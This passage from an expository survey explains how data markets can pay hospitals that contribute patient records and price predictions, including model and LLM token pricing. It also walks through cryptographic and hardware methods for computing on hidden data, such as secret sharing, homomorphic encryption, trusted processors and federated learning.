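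Computing the Shapley shares exactly is also impractical in a large market. Three hospitals form only eight groups, including the empty one, but thirty form over a billion, and each group may need its own trained model. The operator can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of joining orders. Under the paper's formula, estimating the shares of 100 sellers to within 0.05 with 95% probability requires about 74,000 sampled orders per seller. A standard bound on sampling error gives fewer than 2,000, but sampling even that many orders requires training a great many models.

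### Penalising similar data

To discourage copying, Agarwal and colleagues multiply each seller's Shapley share by e^(−λs), where s is the total similarity between that seller's data and everyone else's. An identical dataset adds 1 to s, and an unrelated one adds 0. With λ = ln 2, the value in their theorem, each dataset on the market that is identical to a seller's halves that seller's share.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Unpaid |
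|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, no copies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley, A enters twice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| With penalty, no copies | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| With penalty, A enters twice | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

Copying now lowers Hospital A's income from ¼ of the revenue to ⅙. However, the penalty also withholds half the revenue from two honest hospitals that happen to hold the same data. It leaves room for sabotage too. Hospital A can give up 1/12 of the revenue to reduce Hospital B's income by ⅙ of the revenue, which could be worthwhile if A wanted to drive B out of the market.

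Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can pay out all the revenue, treat identical sellers equally and resist copying. A rule that meets the last two conditions must therefore leave some revenue unpaid. The operator cannot tell Hospital A's second entry from an honest third hospital with the same records, so if it pays three honest hospitals ⅓ each, it must pay A ⅔ for entering twice. If a contract limits each hospital to one entry, the operator can use ordinary Shapley shares.

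The theorem on copying covers only exact copies and assumes that they do not change the prediction model's accuracy. It does not cover a hospital that alters its records slightly before entering them again. The market model also assumes that sellers cannot change the quality of their data, do not know what buyers will predict and have no privacy concerns. The privacy assumption is plausible for anonymous counts of shoppers but not for patient records.

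### Charging every copy an entry fee

Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) object in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* that the similarity penalty cuts the pay of honest sellers. In their market, everyone who sells data must also buy a model, so a seller who enters copies of the same data to collect more must also buy a model for each copy. Participants pay a deposit on entry and get back the part for any accuracy the final model did not deliver. The market then pays out all the remaining money in proportion to Shapley values, which count both the model's accuracy and each participant's gain from it.

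Suppose Hospitals A and B treat different kinds of patients. Each can train a model with an accuracy of 0.3 alone, and together they reach 0.8. At $100,000 per unit of accuracy, each pays $50,000 for its improvement and receives $50,000, so both break even. If A enters twice, it pays $100,000 and receives about $67,000, and B gains the roughly $33,000 that A loses.

Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that sellers cannot earn more by copying their data under four assumptions: copies do not change the model, more data never reduce its accuracy, accuracy has a maximum, and the datasets are complementary, meaning that each new dataset adds at least as much to a large collection as to a small one. They note that complementarity is sufficient but not necessary.

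Without it, the protection can fail. Suppose two hospitals hold identical records that already give each an accuracy of 0.9, and the clinic has no useful data. The clinic pays $90,000 for its improvement. Under the formula, each hospital receives $30,000 and the clinic gets $30,000 back. If Hospital A enters twice, it receives $37,500. A's own predictions do not improve, so the market refunds the whole deposit and the copy costs A nothing. The entry fee therefore works best when participants all need each other's data, and less well when hospitals sell to a clinic that has none.

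Ohrimenko and colleagues tested the scheme on images of handwritten digits. One participant held 0s and 8s, and the other held 2s and 8s and entered up to four extra copies of its data. With Shapley values based only on accuracy, the copier's combined share rose with every copy, but with the new formula the two participants' shares stayed equal. In a separate test, adding as many as 50 copies of one participant's 1,000 images lowered overall accuracy only slightly, which supports the assumption that copies barely change the model.

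The market also has to stop participants from submitting an unimportant prediction task, paying little, and then using the model for something more valuable. Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore train each participant's model to do well on that participant's task and badly on everyone else's. The hospitals in the example all want to predict readmission, so they could agree on one task.

### Guaranteeing each seller a minimum

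Even without copying, a market operator can divide revenue unfairly by choosing whose data to use. If Hospitals A and B hold equally good records, the operator may earn as much from the clinic by using only A's, leaving B with nothing. Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, give every seller a minimum payment and look for the choice of data that earns the most while meeting those minimums.

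They prove that this problem is NP-hard even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They give a fast approximate method for data with diminishing returns, where each dataset adds less to a large collection than to a small one. It guarantees the operator and every seller at least a fraction of their targets. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that fraction is roughly one divided by the natural logarithm of the number of sellers. With 1,000 sellers, it is about a seventh, so a seller whose target is $7,000 might be sure of only about $1,000.

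Three hospitals could try every combination, so they would not need the approximation. Their harder problem would be setting the minimums, since each hospital would want a high minimum. Joseph and colleagues leave truthful reporting of the minimums to future work.

### Getting hospitals to report their true costs

To share records, a hospital has to spend staff time, pay for legal advice and accept some risk to its patients' privacy. The operator should buy more from hospitals with low costs, but only the hospitals know their costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that both leave-one-out and Shapley payments give hospitals a reason to lie about them.

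Suppose T units of data are worth 12T − T² to the clinic, and supplying q units costs a hospital c × q². Hospitals A and B both have a true c of 1. The operator asks each hospital for its c and buys the amounts that maximise the clinic's value minus the reported costs. Hospital B reports its true c, and A considers reporting 2. All amounts of money are in thousands of dollars.

| A reports | Units from A | Units from B | Leave-one-out payment to A | A's profit | VCG payment to A | A's profit |
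|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 (false) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.24 | 1.80 | 6.48 | 5.04 |

When hospital A exaggerates its cost, the operator buys less data from A and more from B. The extra data from B keep the clinic's predictions nearly as good, so A's leave-one-out payment falls by only 1.76, while its true cost falls by 2.56. A profits because it does not pay for the extra work it causes B.

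The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule corrects this by counting B's costs in A's payment. It pays A the clinic's value minus B's cost when A takes part, less the same quantity when A stays out. If A is honest, the payment is (32 − 4) − (27 − 9) = 10. Any change A makes to the allocation now changes its profit by the same amount as the total gain. Since the operator maximises the total gain when reports are true, A cannot do better by lying.

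Myerson's rule gets the same result in another way. It pays a hospital its reported cost plus a bonus. The bonus is the sum of the amounts the operator would still have bought from the hospital at each higher cost it could have reported. In the example, the cost is 4 and the bonus is 6, for the same total of 10. Fan and colleagues prove that the two rules always agree if the operator can choose the amounts freely. With a further restriction, such as proportions that must add up to 100%, VCG may cost more than Myerson's rule.

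The clinic has to pay more to get truthful reports. It would pay the two hospitals $20,000 under VCG, compared with $10,000 under leave-one-out if both told the truth. But the hospitals would not tell the truth under leave-one-out. In Fan and colleagues' simulation with three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under Shapley payments. Fan and colleagues also prove that no rule cheaper than Myerson's both gets truthful reports and covers every hospital's costs.

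These results assume that everyone knows what the data are worth to the clinic. Their guarantee that the clinic gains from the deal holds only if the hospitals' data overlap, so that their separate contributions add up to no more than their joint value. Suppose instead that the data are worth $10,000 with both hospitals and nothing with either alone, and that each hospital's cost is $1,000. VCG would pay each hospital $9,000, or $18,000 in total. Fan and colleagues have no solution for complementary data, which Ohrimenko and colleagues' theorem requires.

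Fan and colleagues prove that if the clinic's value is private too, no rule can always arrange the best trades while also getting honest reports from both sides, leaving nobody worse off and avoiding a loss for the operator. Suppose one hospital's data are worth $10,000 to the clinic and cost $4,000 to supply. VCG would charge the clinic $4,000 and pay the hospital $10,000, so the operator would lose $6,000. The operator can give up one of the four goals, for instance by accepting that some worthwhile trades will not happen. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the conflict only because the sellers in their model have no costs to report.

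### Checking hospitals against each other

Honest cost reports are of little use if sellers invent their records. A test set can expose bad data, but the operator may not have one. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a market in which contributors' data can only be checked against each other.

Buyers in this market want a single average, such as the usual length of stay for heart-failure patients. Each contributor can collect records from the same population at its own cost per record, but it can also collect fewer than it promised and invent the rest. The operator compares the averages that two contributors report and deducts an amount proportional to the squared difference. Because honest samples also differ by chance, the operator adds a bonus equal to the deduction expected when contributors are honest.

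Suppose Hospital A can collect a record for $1 and Hospital B for $5, and the operator asks A for 100 records and B for one. If A collects only n records and pads the rest without changing the average, it spends n dollars, and the sampling error in its average adds 10,000/n dollars to its expected deduction. With 100 records, A's collection cost and this expected deduction total $200. With 50 records, A saves $50 on collection but expects to lose another $100, for a total of $250. The operator has set the deduction so that A's total is lowest at 100 records.

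Chen and colleagues' design produces this division of labour, with the cheapest contributor collecting all but one record and the second-cheapest collecting one. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each contributor does best by being honest as long as the other is honest. Chen and colleagues also prove that no equilibrium of any design can earn the market more than the profit possible with honest contributors minus the difference between the two lowest costs per record. In the example, having to check A's honesty costs the market only $4.

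Individual payments can be very far from these averages. The operator compares A's 100 records with a single record from B, which may be unusual by chance. By the paper's formula, A's payment has a standard deviation of about $14,000, for work that costs A $100. Payments can be negative, so an honest A could owe thousands of dollars. Asking each hospital for about 50 records would reduce A's standard deviation to about $140 and raise B's to about $700, while adding about $200 to the cost of collection. Real hospitals would probably prefer that, but the theorem is only about average profit.

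Chen and colleagues also prove that no design that collects real data can make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. If nobody else collects data, the operator has nothing to compare A's report with, so A could draw invented numbers from a plausible distribution and be paid as much as for real ones, without the cost of collecting them. An independent test set removes this problem because it does not depend on the other contributors' honesty.

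For the same reason, the equilibrium protects against one dishonest hospital but not against two that collude. If A and B agreed to report the same invented average, the deduction would be zero and A would keep a bonus of about $10,000. The design also requires that the contributors' costs and the buyers' values be public and that the data follow a bell curve of known spread. All contributors must also sample the same population, so a veterans' hospital whose patients really do stay longer would appear to be misreporting.

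### When a person's asking price is itself private

Hospitals may also have to pay patients for the use of their records. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) treats privacy as something people can sell in measured amounts. An analyst wants to estimate a statistic about a population, and each person's cost depends on how much privacy they lose, measured by the ε of differential privacy. Only the people themselves know their costs, so the analyst needs a payment rule that leads them to report those costs truthfully.

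A seller's cost of sharing data may reveal the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a diagnosis of alcohol dependence and would want $500 each to take part in a study, while the other 900 would accept $20. A patient who asks for $500 has in effect disclosed the diagnosis. If the analyst buys only from patients who accept $20, the analyst will conclude that nobody has the condition.

Ghosh and Roth prove that if people's privacy costs can be related to their data in any way, no rule that asks people to report their costs and leaves none of them worse off can produce a usefully accurate estimate. A useful estimate has to respond to the reports, so everyone who reports loses a little privacy. Some people may mind that loss more than any payment the rule offers, and reporting a high cost doesn't protect them, because the report itself affects the estimate.

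Later work relaxed parts of this setting. Ligett and Roth (2012), in *Take it or Leave it*, studied how to run a survey when participants have privacy costs, without assuming anything about how those costs are distributed. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) instead assumes that costs are drawn from probability distributions. An observer's uncertainty about an individual's cost then adds to the privacy from the auction's own randomness. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the cost. Ligett and Roth mention a proposal to base it on how much the published result reveals about a person, which can be much less than ε allows.

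The same problem can arise when the sellers are institutions. A hospital with an unusually high readmission rate may ask for more money because its records would embarrass it. If the operator turns down the most expensive sellers, it may lose the records that would most improve the model's predictions of which patients will be readmitted.

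## Theorems on the price of a single answer

The hospitals must also decide what to charge the clinic. In an auction for accuracy, one payment covers a whole prediction task, but a per-query sale needs a price for each answer. The buyer can also ask again, combine several cheap answers or pass answers on to others. Much of the theory began in finance, where a forecast loses value as more investors act on it.

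### Selling the forecast or selling the fund

An analyst who knows something about a company that other investors do not can sell them her forecast, which economists call a direct sale. Or she can run a fund that uses the forecast to invest and sell shares in the fund, which is an indirect sale. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) gives search advertising as another example of an indirect sale. A search engine could sell advertisers a list of people likely to want a product, but it earns more by keeping the list and selling advertising space beside the search results.

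Admati and Pfleiderer (1986), in *A monopolistic market for information*, studied direct sales. Investors who buy the forecast trade on it, which moves the market price and reveals part of the forecast to people who did not pay. The seller may therefore earn more by selling a less accurate forecast than the one she has, as Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) explain in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*. Adding a different random error to each investor's forecast also helps the seller, because the errors cancel out across many investors and do not affect the price.

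*Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares selling a forecast directly to investors with selling them shares in a fund that trades on it. If investors all start with the same information and the fund charges a fixed price per share, either method can earn more. A direct sale lets the seller capture more of the forecast's value to investors, while a fund gives her more control over how they use it. The fund earns more when the market price would otherwise reveal much of the forecast. If she can charge an entry fee as well as a price per share, the fund always earns more. Its advantage may disappear when investors have private information of their own, because a direct sale lets each of them buy only the information he lacks.

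An entry fee helps because a single price per unit leaves buyers with part of the gain. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients. A prediction is worth $10 to the clinic for the patient it helps most, and the value falls evenly to zero for the patient it helps least. The best single price is $5, which sells 500 predictions for $2,500. If the hospitals instead charge a fee of just under $5,000 and nothing per prediction, the clinic buys all 1,000 and the hospitals collect nearly all of the value. But to set that fee, the hospitals have to know what the predictions are worth to the clinic.

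A per-query sale lies between the two methods, because the clinic sees the score and can use it however it likes. For a fully indirect sale, the hospitals could sell home visits and send nurses to the patients with the highest predicted risk, without telling the clinic anyone's score. That would give the hospitals more control, but they would have to employ the nurses.

The finance results matter more when buyers compete with each other. *Information Sale and Competition* shows that the intensity of this competition strongly affects how a seller should sell demand forecasts and how much she profits. If two insurers use the same predictions to compete for the same healthy customers, the predictions could be worth less to each of them, whereas two clinics in different towns lose nothing if both buy predictions.

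### What one prediction is worth

A prediction is worth paying for only if it might change what the buyer does. Suppose a nurse's visit costs a clinic $200 and always prevents a readmission that would cost it $1,000. A visit is worthwhile for any patient whose risk of readmission is above 20%. Without predictions, a clinic where 10% of patients are readmitted would visit nobody, and one where 30% are readmitted would visit everybody.

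| Average per patient | Clinic with 10% returning | Clinic with 30% returning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without predictions | $100 | $200 |
| Cost with perfect predictions | $20 | $60 |
| Value of perfect predictions | $80 | $140 |
| Value of a test that finds half of the returning patients, with no false alarms | $40 | $20 |

The partial test is worth more to the clinic that values perfect predictions less. The hospitals can profit from this difference even if they don't know which clinic is which. If they charge $140 for perfect predictions and $40 for the partial test, the clinics choose different products and the hospitals earn $180 for one patient at each clinic. If they sold only perfect predictions, they could earn at most $160, by charging each clinic $80.

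Bergemann and Ottaviani describe general results about the most profitable menu. It always includes the fully accurate version, and every cheaper version still removes some uncertainty completely. For a yes-or-no outcome, a cheaper test has either no false positives or no false negatives. Nobody has yet fully worked out the most profitable menu when there are many possible outcomes and actions.

The seller can also make the price depend on the answer. For example, a company that buys a marketing list pays only for consumers who match its criteria. But if the hospitals charged only for patients flagged as high-risk, they would earn more by flagging more patients.

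### Prices that buyers cannot beat by combining answers

A price list allows arbitrage if a buyer can get an expensive answer for less by combining cheaper ones. Suppose the hospitals sell the number of readmissions among men for $6 and the number among women for $6. They cannot charge $15 for the total, because a buyer could get both counts for $12 and add them. In 2012, Koutris and co-authors proposed a method in which the seller sets prices for a few standard extracts of a database. The price of any other question is then the cost of the cheapest set of extracts that would answer it.

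Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018), in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, applied the idea to trained models. The operator trains the best model it can, then adds fresh random noise to a copy of the model's weights for each sale. A buyer with a small budget gets a noisier model for less money, and the operator does not have to train again.

Variance measures noise as the average squared size of the random errors. If a buyer averages two copies of a model whose independent errors each have a variance of 2, the average has a variance of (2 + 2)/4 = 1. A model with variance 1 can therefore cost at most twice as much as one with variance 2, because otherwise buyers would average two of the noisier copies instead.

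In general, let x be one divided by the variance, so that a higher x means a more accurate model, and let p(x) be the price. By giving more weight to the more accurate copy, a buyer can combine copies with accuracies x and y into one with accuracy x + y. Chen, Koutris and Kumar prove that prices rule out arbitrage if and only if they meet two conditions:

- p(x) ≤ p(y) whenever x ≤ y
- p(x + y) ≤ p(x) + p(y)

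The second condition sets a minimum price for noisier versions. If the model with variance 1 costs $100, the one with variance 4 must cost at least $25. If it cost $20, a buyer could average four copies and get variance 1 for $80. The same arithmetic applies to single predictions if the operator adds fresh noise to each one, since a clinic could ask about the same patient four times and average the answers.

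The conditions do not stop buyers from sharing. Suppose two clinics each pay $50 for a model with variance 2 and exchange copies. By combining the two models, each clinic gets a model with variance 1, but together they have paid the price of only one such model. The hospitals would need a contract that forbids sharing.

Many price lists meet both conditions, and the operator wants the one that earns the most. To find it, the operator needs market research on how many buyers want each level of accuracy and what they would pay. Chen, Koutris and Kumar prove that finding the best prices is computationally hard, and give a fast approximate method with a guarantee on the revenue. In their experiments, the method's prices earned almost as much as those from an exhaustive search, and the method ran orders of magnitude faster.

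Cong and colleagues point out that the scheme works only for models trained with a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights qualifies, so the hospitals could use the scheme for a simple readmission model, but generally not for a neural network.

### Paying for privacy out of the price

*Dealer* (2020) combines arbitrage-free prices with payments to the people who supply the data. Each data owner limits how much privacy they are willing to lose, measured by the ε of differential privacy. Some limits are fixed, and others are negotiable for extra pay. The operator trains several versions of a model and sells them at different prices. The better versions use a larger ε and draw only on data whose owners allow that much privacy loss. Shapley values determine how much each owner receives.

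*Dealer* also criticises pricing by the amount of noise, because buyers care about how well a model works for them. In its design, the operator therefore asks potential buyers what they would pay for a given level of usefulness and uses the answers to price the versions it has trained.

Compensating patients for lost privacy can require higher prices than the arbitrage conditions do. For example, a standard way to make a count differentially private is to add noise with variance 2/ε², which gives a variance of 2 at ε = 1 and 8 at ε = 0.5. A buyer must therefore average four answers at ε = 0.5 to match the accuracy of one at ε = 1. If the privacy losses are simply added up, patients lose twice as much privacy from the four answers as from the one.

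Suppose the hospitals charge $40 for an answer at ε = 1 and owe their patients $10 for each unit of ε. At ε = 0.1, a buyer would need 100 answers to match the accuracy of the $40 one, so a price of $0.40 each would prevent arbitrage. But each answer costs the hospitals $1 in compensation, so they have to charge more than $1 for a very inaccurate answer, and few buyers may want it at that price.

Data owners may also exaggerate what their privacy is worth to them. *Integrated Private Data Trading Systems for Data Marketplaces* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the private query with a way of buying data that gives owners no reason to exaggerate. In earlier designs, the operator chose and paid the sellers before a random process replaced some of their answers with noise, so it paid for answers it never received.

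In the new design, a single random draw settles both the payment and the answer. With probability q, a person reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question and receives a payment. Otherwise the report is a random answer and the person receives nothing. The reports are differentially private with

ε = ln[(1 + q)/(1 − q)].

With q = ½, this is the coin-flip survey with ε = ln 3. People who ask for more have a lower q. A version of Myerson's rule sets the payment, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose people can ask for anything from $0 to $100 per unit of ε, and q falls evenly from 1 to 0 over that range. Someone who asks for $50 has a q of ½. If chosen, she receives about $73 for a privacy loss she values at about $55.

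In Li and colleagues' experiments, two versions of the design gave more accurate answers than buying and querying separately on the same budget. However, their privacy proof covers only the reported answers. A person is paid only if her answer is true, so anyone who sees the payments can tell which answers are true. The design is meant for markets where people do not trust the operator, so the operator would need a way to pay people without learning who they are.

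### Whether the seller counts honestly

If the hospitals charge a fixed amount per risk score, the clinic can check the bill by counting its own questions. Checking is harder if the clinic buys written answers from a language model, because most providers charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or only a few letters.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging by the token gives the provider a reason to lie about how many tokens the model produced. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can claim that the model produced "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The buyer sees the same word either way and cannot tell how the model split it.

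Competition can make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a price per token 20% below an honest rival's and report 25% more tokens. It would earn as much per answer as the rival and attract more customers.

One possible safeguard is to make the provider publish the probabilities the model used to choose each token. Many providers use top-p sampling, which allows only the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability of p. A buyer could then reject any split that includes a token the model could not have chosen. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard.

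A dishonest provider does not need the longest split, however. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that divides a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true split if it is not. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With a small Llama model, the highest overcharges were:

| Top-p setting | Largest overcharge |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.2% |
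| 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.28% |

The extra revenue could exceed the cost of running the check. The program worked when the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, was above 1, as is common in creative writing. A risk report for a clinic would probably use a lower temperature, which gives a provider fewer opportunities for this kind of cheating. The experiments measured what a provider could do and found no actual cases of such cheating.

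Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. If the token "Dam" cost more than its three letters priced separately, a provider whose model produced the letters one by one would gain by reporting "Dam". If "Dam" cost less, a provider whose model produced it would gain by reporting the three letters. So when an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, each token must cost the same as its characters combined, or the provider can gain by misreporting how the answer was split into tokens.

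A provider can calculate its price per character by multiplying its price per token by its average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and four characters per token, it would charge $2.50 per million characters and keep roughly the same average profit. Its profit on individual answers would vary, because computing costs still depend on tokens. In the experiments, between 92% and 94% of the Llama model's answers remained profitable. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers to prompts in languages other than English. Providers might respond by raising prices for people who write in those languages.

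Charging by the character does not stop a provider from making its model more long-winded or from substituting a cheaper model. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) considers auditing bills instead of introducing a new payment rule. Even when a provider bills honestly, the charge for the same text can vary because a model may split it into tokens differently on different occasions. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) examines this problem.

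### Menus of token prices

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, ask what a single profit-maximising provider would charge if everyone counted honestly. In their main example, the accuracy of an answer is

x^α · y^β · (b + z)^γ,

where x is the number of tokens the user sends, y the number the model writes, and z the number used to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on specialised data. The constant b is the model's quality before fine-tuning. The exponents add up to less than 1, so each extra token helps less than the one before.

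Users differ in how many tasks they have and how much they value accuracy on each, but Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single number, θ, determines how many tokens each user buys. In their worked example, θ is the value of a task multiplied by the square root of the share of tasks the user needs done. A user who values accuracy at 1 on a quarter of the tasks and a user who values it at 0.5 on all of them both have θ = 0.5, so they choose the same plan.

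The provider earns the most by offering plans that combine an upfront fee with a price per token. In the example, each token costs the provider 0.125, and users choose the following plans:

| User's θ | Price per token | Markup over cost | Upfront fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% | 0.08 |
| 0.67 | 0.167 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 0% | 0.71 |

In the paper's formulas, the markup per token falls with use and the upfront fee rises, although the abstract mentions higher markups for more intensive users. Users with θ below one-third, about 56% of potential users in the example, buy nothing, even though each would value some tokens at more than the cost of supplying them. The provider excludes these users because a plan cheap enough for them would also attract users who would otherwise pay more.

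In the same example, the provider would earn a profit of about 0.101 if it could specify which tasks buyers used their tokens for. It earns about 0.090, or roughly 11% less, if buyers can spend the tokens as they like.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's later paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), describes the best contract as a committed budget, which the buyer pays for in advance and spends on tokens priced at cost. The paper finds similar plans at Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. It also shows that competition from open-source models affects which users the provider serves and how much computing those users buy.

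Many language models now reason step by step before answering, and the provider can charge for the tokens this reasoning uses. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a provider that sets both the price per token and a default amount of reasoning. More reasoning can improve the answer, but it costs more and takes longer. Users can accept the default, choose their own amount or leave. The default changes how much reasoning they get only if they value not having to choose. Otherwise, every user who stays gets the amount that is best for them at that price.

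### Buyers who learn from the answers

Most of these results assume that a buyer uses an answer only for the case he asked about. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, for example, tokens have value only because they help with the user's own tasks. But a clinic could use the answers to train its own model and then stop paying, which limits what the hospitals can charge for many predictions. A plan with an upfront fee and free predictions would make training that model especially cheap.

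The arbitrage conditions do not solve this problem. Chen, Koutris and Kumar's conditions cover buyers who average noisy copies of a model, but not buyers who train a new model on the answers they buy. Koutris and co-authors' method for databases counts a set of purchases as arbitrage only if the purchased answers determine another answer exactly. A copy that agreed with the hospitals' model on 98 of 100 patients would not count as arbitrage, but it might be good enough for the clinic.

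## Cryptographic methods, what they hide and what they cost

Under any payment rule or price list, somebody has to train the model on the hospitals' records, score each contribution and answer the clinic's questions. An operator that did this in the ordinary way would see every record. Several methods allow the same work to be done on hidden data. They differ in whom the hospitals have to trust and in computing time, which ranges from a few per cent more than the ordinary way to tens of thousands of times as much.

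### Adding up secret numbers

Suppose the three hospitals want to know how many of their heart-failure patients returned within thirty days last year, but none will tell the others its count. Hospital A had 120, Hospital B had 85 and Hospital C had 210. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum. Each hospital then splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

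| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum, last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 731 | 402 | 987 | 120 |
| B's count | 254 | 618 | 213 | 85 |
| C's count | 909 | 77 | 224 | 210 |
| Sum, last three digits | 894 | 97 | 424 | 415 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces only the result. The three results add up to 1,415, and the last three digits, 415, are the true total.

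This method is called additive secret sharing. Hospital B learns nothing about A's count from the 402 it received, because A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 999 whatever its count was. More computing power would not help B, for the same reason.

However, B and C together can subtract their own counts from the published total and find that A had 120. No cryptography can prevent this, because they need only the total and their own counts. With only three hospitals, a published sum protects each hospital's count only if the other two don't share theirs with each other.

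### From sums to predictions

A risk prediction also requires multiplication, because the model multiplies each of the patient's details by a weight. Suppose the parties hold shares of a weight x and of a patient's detail y. The usual method, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, set out, uses up three numbers prepared in advance: random a and b, and their product c. The parties hold these as shares too, so nobody knows them. They reveal only e = a − x and f = b − y, which look random because a and b are random. Each party can then calculate its own share of

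xy = c − e·b − f·a + e·f.

If x is 6, y is 7, a is 10 and b is 4, then e is 4 and f is −3, and the formula gives 40 − 16 + 30 − 12 = 42.

The parties can add shares without communicating, but they must exchange messages for each multiplication. Any computation can be built from these two operations, which is the basis of secure computation. The clinic could split a patient's details into shares, the hospitals could run the model on them, and only the clinic would combine the shares of the answer. If the hospitals also hold the model as shares, none of them can run it or sell it alone. Training works the same way but needs many more multiplications.

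Neural networks also use exponentials and comparisons, each of which takes many exchanges. In ordinary use, multiplying large tables of numbers takes most of a language model's computing time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains that with cryptography, the small steps between the multiplications take the most time instead. Many designers replace those steps with simpler approximations, which save time but slightly change the model.

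The hospitals don't need a trusted operator, but they do need to trust each other to follow the instructions. Most systems assume that participants are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the instructions but may study everything they receive. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 make this assumption and only four protect against participants who break the rules. Some systems also use a helper, such as a dealer who prepares the random numbers, and stop protecting privacy if the helper colludes with a participant. Three hospitals with a contract and reputations to protect could reasonably accept these conditions, but a market open to anonymous sellers could not.

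The first large practical use of secure computation was an auction of sugar-beet contracts in Denmark in January 2008. The European Union had cut its sugar subsidies and Danisco, the only beet processor in the country, had closed a factory, so farmers needed to trade production rights. A farmer's bid shows how productive his farm is, and Danisco could have used that knowledge when it next sold him a contract. Danisco, the growers' association and a research group therefore jointly ran the auction using secure computation, which hid the bids from Danisco. The computation took about 30 minutes, and farmers traded rights to 25,000 tons. Running the auction this way cost less than hiring consultants. Of the participants who answered a survey, 80% said it was important that the bids stayed confidential.

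The Danish auction showed that commercial rivals would rely on the method. Its computation was little more than adding up bids and comparing supply with demand at each price, whereas a neural network needs far more arithmetic.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on numbers it cannot read. The clinic encrypts a patient's details with its own key and sends them to the hospitals' server. The server computes the risk without decrypting anything and returns an encrypted answer that only the clinic can decrypt.

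A toy version that encrypts single bits shows how this is possible. Suppose the clinic's secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, the clinic adds a small even number and a multiple of 101 to it. It might encrypt one 1 as 1 + 6 + 707 = 714 and another as 1 + 4 + 505 = 510. To decrypt a number, it divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. The server can multiply 714 by 510 to get 364,140 without knowing the key. When the clinic decrypts that number, the remainder is 35, which is odd, so it reads the product of the two bits as 1.

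The small numbers that hide the bits, called noise, grow with each multiplication. They began at 7 and 5 and are now 35. If the server multiplies by 510 again, the noise reaches 175, which is larger than the key. The clinic then gets a remainder of 74 and wrongly reads 0. Real schemes use much larger numbers and must periodically refresh the encrypted values to reduce the noise, a step called bootstrapping. Xu (2025), in *Better Incentives*, a dissertation on private machine learning, notes that bootstrapping also adds cryptographic settings that non-experts find hard to choose.

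The clinic does not have to trust anybody to keep the patient's details private, but it must trust the server to run the right model, because the clinic sees only the final number. For training, the hospitals could encrypt their records under a joint key that works only if all of them take part. According to Bluemke and colleagues, homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while secure computation needs less computation but many more messages.

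### Sealed processors

With trusted hardware, the hospitals send encrypted records to a processor that decrypts them only inside a protected area. They first request a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it is running, and send their records only if it is the program they agreed on. The processor can then train a model or answer the clinic's questions using unencrypted numbers, which makes it much faster than the cryptographic methods.

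The hospitals no longer have to trust the owner of the machine, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also need somebody to read the program, because the signed statement identifies the program but doesn't show it is harmless. Researchers have found a growing number of ways to extract secrets from such hardware, some of which involve physical access to the machine.

### Training without moving the records

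In federated learning, each hospital downloads the current model and trains it briefly on its own patient records, which never leave the hospital. It sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central server, which averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round.

The changes can still reveal information about the records, and researchers have shown how to reconstruct training data from them. Xu concludes that with federated learning "privacy is improved, but not preserved", and points out that the company running the server is often the one people want to keep their data from.

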